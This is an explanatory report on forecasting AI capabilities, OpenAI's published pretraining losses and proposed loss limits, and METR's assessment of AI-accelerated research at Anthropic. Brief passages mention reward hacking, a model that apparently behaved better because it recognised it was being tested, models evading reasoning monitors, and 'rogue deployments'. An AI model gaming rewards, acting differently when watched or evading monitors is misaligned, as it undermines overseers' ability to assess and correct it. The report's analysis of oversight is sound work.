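| Delphi's GSM8K score, standard curve | 1,000 times | 13 points |
| Delphi's GSM8K score, with hints | 1,000 times | Under 3 points |
| Llama 2 70B on three kinds of task | 5 times | 0.2 to 3.1 points |

The Delphi results show that abilities are much harder to forecast than loss. An error of 3 points on a score of 25.9% is nearly 12% of the score, about sixty times the relative error in the loss forecast. This was still one of the better forecasts of an ability. According to Patel and colleagues, earlier research found that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably.

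OpenAI and Meta made forecasts for much larger models than outside researchers did, and their forecasts may have been just as accurate. Readers can't compare their accuracy without error figures.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

All these forecasts start from the compute used in pretraining, though some also use models that have had post-training. In 2023, ignoring post-training left out relatively little, at least for exams. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model did as well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, as the version trained on human feedback.

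Reinforcement learning has since made this omission much larger. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the estimated limit for finished models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but well below it on difficult mathematics and following instructions. Even that limit can be too low. For a model pretrained with about 10^24 operations, as Olmo 3.1 Think was, they estimate a limit of 54% on the hardest MATH problems, but Olmo scored 96.2% on MATH as a whole. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the full set includes easier problems and Olmo could write out long reasoning. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a forecast based only on pretraining would badly underestimate what such a model can do.

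A trial on a small model can also be a poor guide to how a change late in training will affect a large one. When Meta added practice questions from GSM8K and MATH near the end of pretraining, an 8-billion-parameter model's results improved by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively, but the 405-billion-parameter model's results barely changed.

Developers can also let a model write more reasoning before it answers, or let it try several times. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and over 99% in a hundred. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. A forecast therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a version of OpenAI's coding formula for different numbers of attempts and finds that both the exponent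 and the constant multiplying the compute term change. The constant changes by about four orders of magnitude, so a formula fitted for one attempt has to be refitted for a hundred.

When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME mathematics problems. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute used for thinking. Neither chart had numbers on the compute axis, so readers couldn't tell how much compute any result had taken or how much more a further improvement would need. They also couldn't compare OpenAI's results with their own at the same amount of compute.

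Meta's 2025 study of reinforcement-learning compute was much easier to check. It reported fitted curves, a forecast for a large run made by extending one of them, and the run's actual results. Readers can calculate the forecast's error and try the same kind of curve on their own training runs. However, few outsiders can afford to repeat the large run, and another developer's training method may produce a different curve.

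## OpenAI's published loss figures and what they can show

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Frontier developers had almost never published such figures. In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used them to argue that developers should agree on limits and not train models beyond them until they can better monitor what those models do. The post's chart has usable numbers, unlike OpenAI's charts for o1, but it shows loss over time rather than against compute, so outsiders can't fit a scaling law to it.

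### The figures

Each model was tested on predicting the same data, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of company code, held out of training. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining progress.

| Model | Loss per token | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
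| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This small average change can come from a large improvement on a few hard tokens, because much of a program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, is easy to predict.

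The newest models have the lowest losses. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### The case for a limit

Pachocki's argument has three premises:

1. Loss on held-out text tracks a model's general capability, whatever mix of people and AI systems designed the model.
2. Surprising new abilities appear mainly as loss falls, including abilities that nobody is testing for.
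3. Developers can find a way to compare the loss of their base models.

He concludes that developers should agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before results suddenly began to arrive one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up. He published the figures for this reason too. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures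 mattered more.

### Does lower loss mean a more capable model?

Loss has some advantages over benchmarks and training compute. Benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, so a test suitable for GPT-2 is no use for a current model. Training compute has become a poorer guide as training methods have improved. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. California's and New York's AI laws use that amount as a threshold for a frontier model.

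But capability can rise a lot while loss stays almost the same. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Anthropic put numbers on this. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set OpenAI's losses against Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both Faisal and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* give his figures:

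| Model | Loss per token | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's test, but their AECI scores are about 130, 133 and 140. A model with lower loss can also have a lower score. 凤凰网 gives an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8, while Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and a score of 177.4.

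Pachocki anticipated much of this. He says that written reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing loss, and he wants limits based on other measurements as well. He also distinguishes creating an ability in pretraining from bringing it out later. On this view, GPT-4's base model already had the potential that OpenAI later developed into reasoning models. That may be true, but it makes the first premise hard to test, because anyone can credit a later improvement to the base model. For someone setting a limit, the finished model's abilities matter at least as much as the base model's potential. Kaplan treats loss as a lower bound on capability, not an upper bound, so a low loss is a reason for concern, but a model with a high loss may still be highly capable.

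A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers either, as Google DeepMind researchers warn in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.51 in two places, so it ranks the correct token first both times. Its average loss is 0.67. Another model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives a wrong token 0.6 in the second place. Its average loss is lower, at 0.51, but it ranks only one correct token first. Such differences are likely to matter less over a large test set, but they can still affect comparisons between models with similar losses.

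### Did the abilities depend on the loss?

Pachocki said it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which losses. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which would appear when. The links between losses and abilities in OpenAI's series therefore describe what had already happened, and a list of abilities by release date would have described it about as well.

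Research on smaller models makes some link between loss and performance plausible, since accuracy on two sets of exams stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value. But that doesn't establish that a loss of 0.76 produced the mathematical results, because the model that achieved them may also have had better reinforcement learning or more time to think. OpenAI could investigate this by giving base models with losses of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.76 the same post-training, then testing them on the same problems with the same number of attempts. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't have the base models.

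Pachocki makes one prediction, that further transformative abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't say what they will be, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding success was a much better test because it specified the problems and the expected pass rates.

### The steep fall in 2026

Loss on OpenAI's chart fell much faster in 2026 than before. METR fitted two straight lines to the figures for released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

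The second line covers less than a year, so extrapolating it is risky. It also doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole became seven times faster. According to 凤凰网, METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. One likely reason is that before 2026 the index rose mainly through post-training, which doesn't affect the base model's loss.

OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary causes explain most of the fall. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. Once the company solved its pretraining problems,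 it could apply all that research at once and use compute it had not yet been able to exploit. The commenter faults METR for leaving out this explanation. It fits OpenAI's account and the timing, and if it is right, the steep fall was partly catching up, which can't continue indefinitely. But readers would need to know the compute and training method behind each model to tell how much each cause contributed.

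The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. If the test set had 100,000 independent tokens, and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, the average loss would have a standard error of about 0.005. That is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 but far smaller than the fall from about 0.9 to 0.761, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

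A more serious concern is that the test may not represent anything beyond OpenAI's code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures perplexity on different kinds of text separately, rather than assuming that results on one apply to the others. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this test could fall faster than their loss on ordinary prose. Publishing results on several kinds of text would help settle this.

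Anthropic's figures are only a partial check on OpenAI's, because the company used different test data. 凤凰网 gives the loss as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss fell by 0.034 in the first 23 months and by 0.054 in the next 21. This is some evidence that pretraining progress has sped up at more than one company, though the acceleration is much milder than OpenAI's. The two comparisons also use different dates, and METR's leaves out the unreleased model.

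### Why the numbers don't compare directly

Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 come from different tests and use different units, so the gap between them does not show that Anthropic's result is better. Faisal reports that, according to Kaplan, readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

Even on the same text, a tokeniser that packs more text into each token leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokeniser:

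bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Loss is measured in natural logarithms, and dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. A loss of 0.80 per token is therefore 1.15 bits per token. That is 0.29 bits per byte if the average token covers 4 bytes of text, or 0.33 if it covers 3.5 bytes. So two models with the same loss per token can differ by 14% in how well they predict the same text, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

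The problem may affect OpenAI's own series. The company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens covered 3% more text on average, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then understate its improvement over GPT-4. A change made in 2024 can't by itself explain the fall in 2026, but it could make the preceding flat period look flatter than it was.

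Microsoft avoided these problems by using both OpenAI's test set and its tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He stressed that this was a special case because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its data, and suggested that comparisons between companies may need bits per byte and different test sets. Microsoft's result shows that a second company can run the test, but it doesn't confirm the figures OpenAI reported for its own models. The comparison may favour OpenAI if its models trained on other code by the same engineers.

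A fair test of several developers' models would need text that none of the developers had trained on. Secret text is hard to share, and published text can end up in training data. An independent body could hold the text and run the test on each company's servers, though the developers would have to trust that body with access to their base models.

### Could developers agree on a limit?

Pachocki admits that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code, which matters when choosing a limit. If that floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss that a better model could still avoid. If it is 0.30, the same step removes 13%. He expects small reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal reductions in loss may not add equal risk. The dispute over Chinchilla's constants shows how hard a floor is to estimate, even with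 hundreds of training runs.

Kaplan has two further objections, besides the effect of reinforcement learning. One is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making its finished model less useful. Ifeng (凤凰网) lists some of the methods he describes, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, training towards a different objective, and letting the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so this would do the company little harm. Making a finished model's benchmark scores look worse would mean either weakening the product or lying about the results. The objection is strong against a limit that relies on companies' own loss measurements, but weaker against publishing loss when no limit depends on it.

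His other objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to use smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. When a reward is badly designed, the model may learn to pursue the score instead of the intended task. He cites results from automated tests for misaligned behaviour, on which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model of the four, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison is weak evidence about what a limit would do, because it covers only four models and includes no versions of the same model with more or less reinforcement learning.

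There is also an opposing risk that models become harder to monitor as their loss falls. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this finding but argues that the models used as monitors can improve too. Pachocki also expects AI to help with monitoring, but doubts it will help fast enough.

Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, instead of relying on a limit on loss alone. He would keep loss as an early warning. Pachocki also asked for other measurements, so the two positions are closer than the press coverage suggests. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki gives a number at which developers should stop. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits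 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not specify what the safety milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

Any common limit would also need more companies to take part. In early December, people were still calling on Google to publish its loss figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting outside evaluators inside their companies, according to 凤凰网. If they had access to the base models and the test data, these evaluators could rerun the loss tests, including on models the public has never used.

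## What outside reviewers learned from unreleased models

Before OpenAI published its losses, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses risks from AI, had seen how some unreleased models scored. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version of METR's report.

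### METR's earlier reviews

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic started from documents the company had written. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts of Anthropic's report with and without the redactions, so it could see what the company planned to withhold from the public.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger of AI automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Much of the evidence behind the report was private, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring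 for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

METR also started to assess companies as a whole. METR (2025) planned to estimate the risk that each developer would lose control of its AI systems, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Its 2026 Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI systems could already start "rogue deployments" inside the companies that built them, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains. The assessment of Anthropic later that year was mainly about the speed of the company's progress.

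### What METR could see

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

The data covered much more than test scores. As listed by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it included:

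- scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of how efficiently Anthropic's methods used compute and data, in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- training compute, staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time, the amount of code written, and staff surveys
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work

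METR also saw forecasts for a future model and interviewed about fifteen people. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration collected data and discussed the analysis with METR throughout.

Anthropic still excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld relevant information. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR's main advantage over other outsiders was information about how Anthropic develops models.

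### From test scores to a rate of progress

To measure progress over several years, METR needed a score that worked for both old and new models, which no single benchmark provides. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, because those that take both an easy one and a hard one connect the two scales.

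AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, adds the company's internal benchmarks. This lets Anthropic rate models the public has never used. But AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, and outsiders can't recalculate them without the internal results.

METR then compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the later rise at 29 points a year, and METR's ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rise of about 15 points a year. At that earlier rate, 29 points would have taken nearly two years, which is what METR means by two years of progress in one.

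A ratio like this can go up because progress really is faster now or because the earlier rate was unusually slow. METR's results depend a good deal on which models it includes and how it fits the lines.

| Analysis | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
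| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Across different analyses, the estimate varies more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR based its overall judgement on other internal evidence as well as AECI.

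Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why the ratio dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, making their earlier progress look faster than it was. In that case, the lower ratio would be weak evidence about Anthropic. Choosing between these explanations would require giving old and new models tests that none of the developers could have trained for.

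### What the unreleased models added

METR's graph includes an unreleased model from 2022 and three recent unreleased models, labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the three recent models in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Adding data from the newest models, which the public didn't have, raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku model, to 1.9. The increase is small and well within the statistical uncertainty, and outsiders could already see most of the acceleration without the added data.

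thezvi argues that the internal models matter more for the shape of the curve. With public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Such a jump might come from a single large advance and never happen again. The later internal models keep climbing, which makes a single jump a poor explanation.

dprkay used one of Anthropic's own models to redraw the graph and found that a combination of the two fits well. On this reading, scores jumped with Mythos and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A forecaster would expect slower progress from this combination than from METR's single slope, because the jump wouldn't be repeated every year.

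The unreleased models also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model, and dprkay infers that each is a checkpoint of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, much of the new evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from Model 4. Another year of models would do more to settle whether the acceleration will last than closer analysis of the existing ones.

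### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year both before and after October 2025, and a steady increase can't explain why progress sped up. This finding is valuable because outsiders have only rough estimates of the compute behind most of Anthropic's models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra progress from the current acceleration in Anthropic's research. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic makes one extra year of progress each year, and AI contributes about 0.8 years of that. By this simple accounting, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

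A LessWrong user offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes comments on METR's report. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Few people attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing the research, since the agents of the time weren't good enough.

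80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Yet OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so a year of faster progress at Anthropic isn't enough to show that AI is responsible. This is a serious objection to METR's explanation, though it doesn't cast doubt on the acceleration itself. METR may have had a good answer in the data on reinforcement learning, but readers can't see it.

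### The twelvefold polls

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. This was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR thinks the polls and interviews are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but finds them hard to interpret. Its public case relies much more on AECI, which is reasonable because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes METR's 2025 trial, which randomly allowed or banned AI on the tasks of 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than Anthropic's current models, so the trial doesn't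 measure how much AI helps now. But it shows that self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI saved any time.

An average of such answers can also be misleading. If nine people report a threefold gain and one reports a 93-fold gain, the average is twelvefold. The gains that heavy users reported in an earlier Anthropic system card, which wunan discusses on LessWrong, showed signs of this skew, with a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold.

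Even an accurate twelvefold figure would not mean that models improve twelve times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, explains why. Her argument, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), starts from this relationship:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier measures how much improved methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method halves that compute, the multiplier doubles. Suppose training compute and better methods each contributed half of the growth in effective compute. If total growth doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before. If they previously contributed two-thirds of the growth, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range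 of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. In her simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. Progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside the company, which would be worth much more than a team of ten people who have to coordinate.

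Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the twelvefold figure in the polls. The match is weak support for either number, since the calculation assumes the doubling and depends heavily on the weight given to labour. A threefold gain in methods would take about five times the labour if labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, and 27 times if it counted for one-third. Still, the calculation shows that a very large gain in staff productivity is compatible with a much smaller acceleration in the models.

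### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had made several statements about how much AI was helping before METR published. They measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

| Anthropic's source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 risk report, public version | How much AI speeds up research | Significantly, but less than 2 times |
| The same report, private version | How much AI speeds up research | Just below 2 times, possibly more |
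| Opus 5.5 system card | Overall acceleration | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku system card | Rate of progress on AECI | About 1.7 times |
| Staff polls, Claude Mythos 5 | Staff's own productivity | About 6 times |
| Staff polls, newest internal model | Staff's own productivity | About 12 times |

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

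The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it didn't say how close that guess was to a twofold speedup. This mattered because a twofold speedup is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to certain safeguards as its models improve. Anthropic crosses the threshold if progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. 80,000 Hours reports that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

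METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

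METR's figures can't settle whether the ratio exceeds the threshold. Its interval for AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with the threshold near the middle. The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had progressed faster than average for part of the earlier period, its policy would give a lower ratio than METR's method. An estimate this close to the threshold requires a decision about how to act under uncertainty, even if it is calculated more precisely.

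### METR's doubts

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. These tasks are easy to turn into benchmarks and the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's models may be improving fastest on the kind of task that AECI measures. Much of research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, is harder to grade, and progress there could be slower.

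METR had other doubts, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR's conclusions would be too strong if it had given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. But its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently, AI was still taking over more research tasks, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

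The report's forecast is even less certain. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would stop further progress within the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk that the acceleration will continue to grow. But METR changed its view of these limits several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. An outsider with less access could easily have settled on an earlier view without learning that it was wrong.

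METR's staff disagreed among themselves, though most of those on the project accepted the doubling. Many had not expected it, because they thought diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would keep progress from speeding up much. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies the question, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Sceptical reviewers changed their minds after seeing the data, which is some evidence that the data is persuasive. But their judgment is a poor substitute for seeing the data, especially when they say the data is open to several interpretations.

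### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and the full description of the data it had seen. METR replaced that description with a summary and added a table of the important evidence that it could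 and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR says the redactions leave the public unable to properly assess the evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach its own conclusions, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

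Readers can check some parts of the report much better than others. They can compare the AECI trend with public benchmark results, as nostalgebraist did, and redraw the graph, as dprkay did. They have to take METR's word that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The 80% figure is harder to accept on trust, because it is a judgement about evidence that experts could interpret differently. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team might have been less convinced.

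Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk showing others how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though it is still weighing the pros and cons.

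His argument is strongest for details of training methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for evidence about how much AI contributed, if Anthropic could present that evidence without explaining the methods. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. Commercial secrecy and safety are both reasons for many of the same redactions, so outsiders also can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having on these terms, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

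McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, report where it stands against its policy, and announce new steps on safety and security. That analysis would help readers judge METR's conclusions only if it included some of the evidence that Anthropic had removed.

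## Publication, release and internal use: three separate decisions

Anthropic made three separate decisions about the models METR studied. It used them for its own research, did not offer them to the public, and let METR publish how fast they were improving but not most of the evidence. People debating whether AI companies should be more open often treat these as a single decision, although a developer can make each one independently.

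- Publication means making a finding public, such as a test score, a training method or a proof.
- Release means making a model available outside the company, as a service or as weights to download.
- Internal use means using a model for the company's own work, such as writing code or running experiments.

Publication, release and internal use carry different risks. A published method can help a competitor build a stronger model. Releasing a model gives users its abilities, including harmful ones, but may teach them little about how to build another. Internal use gives outsiders nothing, and a company can begin without telling anyone unless a law requires disclosure.

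In all the cases below, the developer could use the model itself.

| Case | What the developer or its staff made public at the time | Could the public use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper on the method and results | Only a smaller version |
| Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, 2021–22 | Detailed papers on training and results | No |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results and forecasts, but not the size, data or compute | Yes, for a fee |
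| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A 244-page system card | No, but about 50 organisations could |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Brief reasons for not releasing it | No |
| OpenAI's mathematics model, October 2026 | 722 manuscripts and some details of how it produced them | No |
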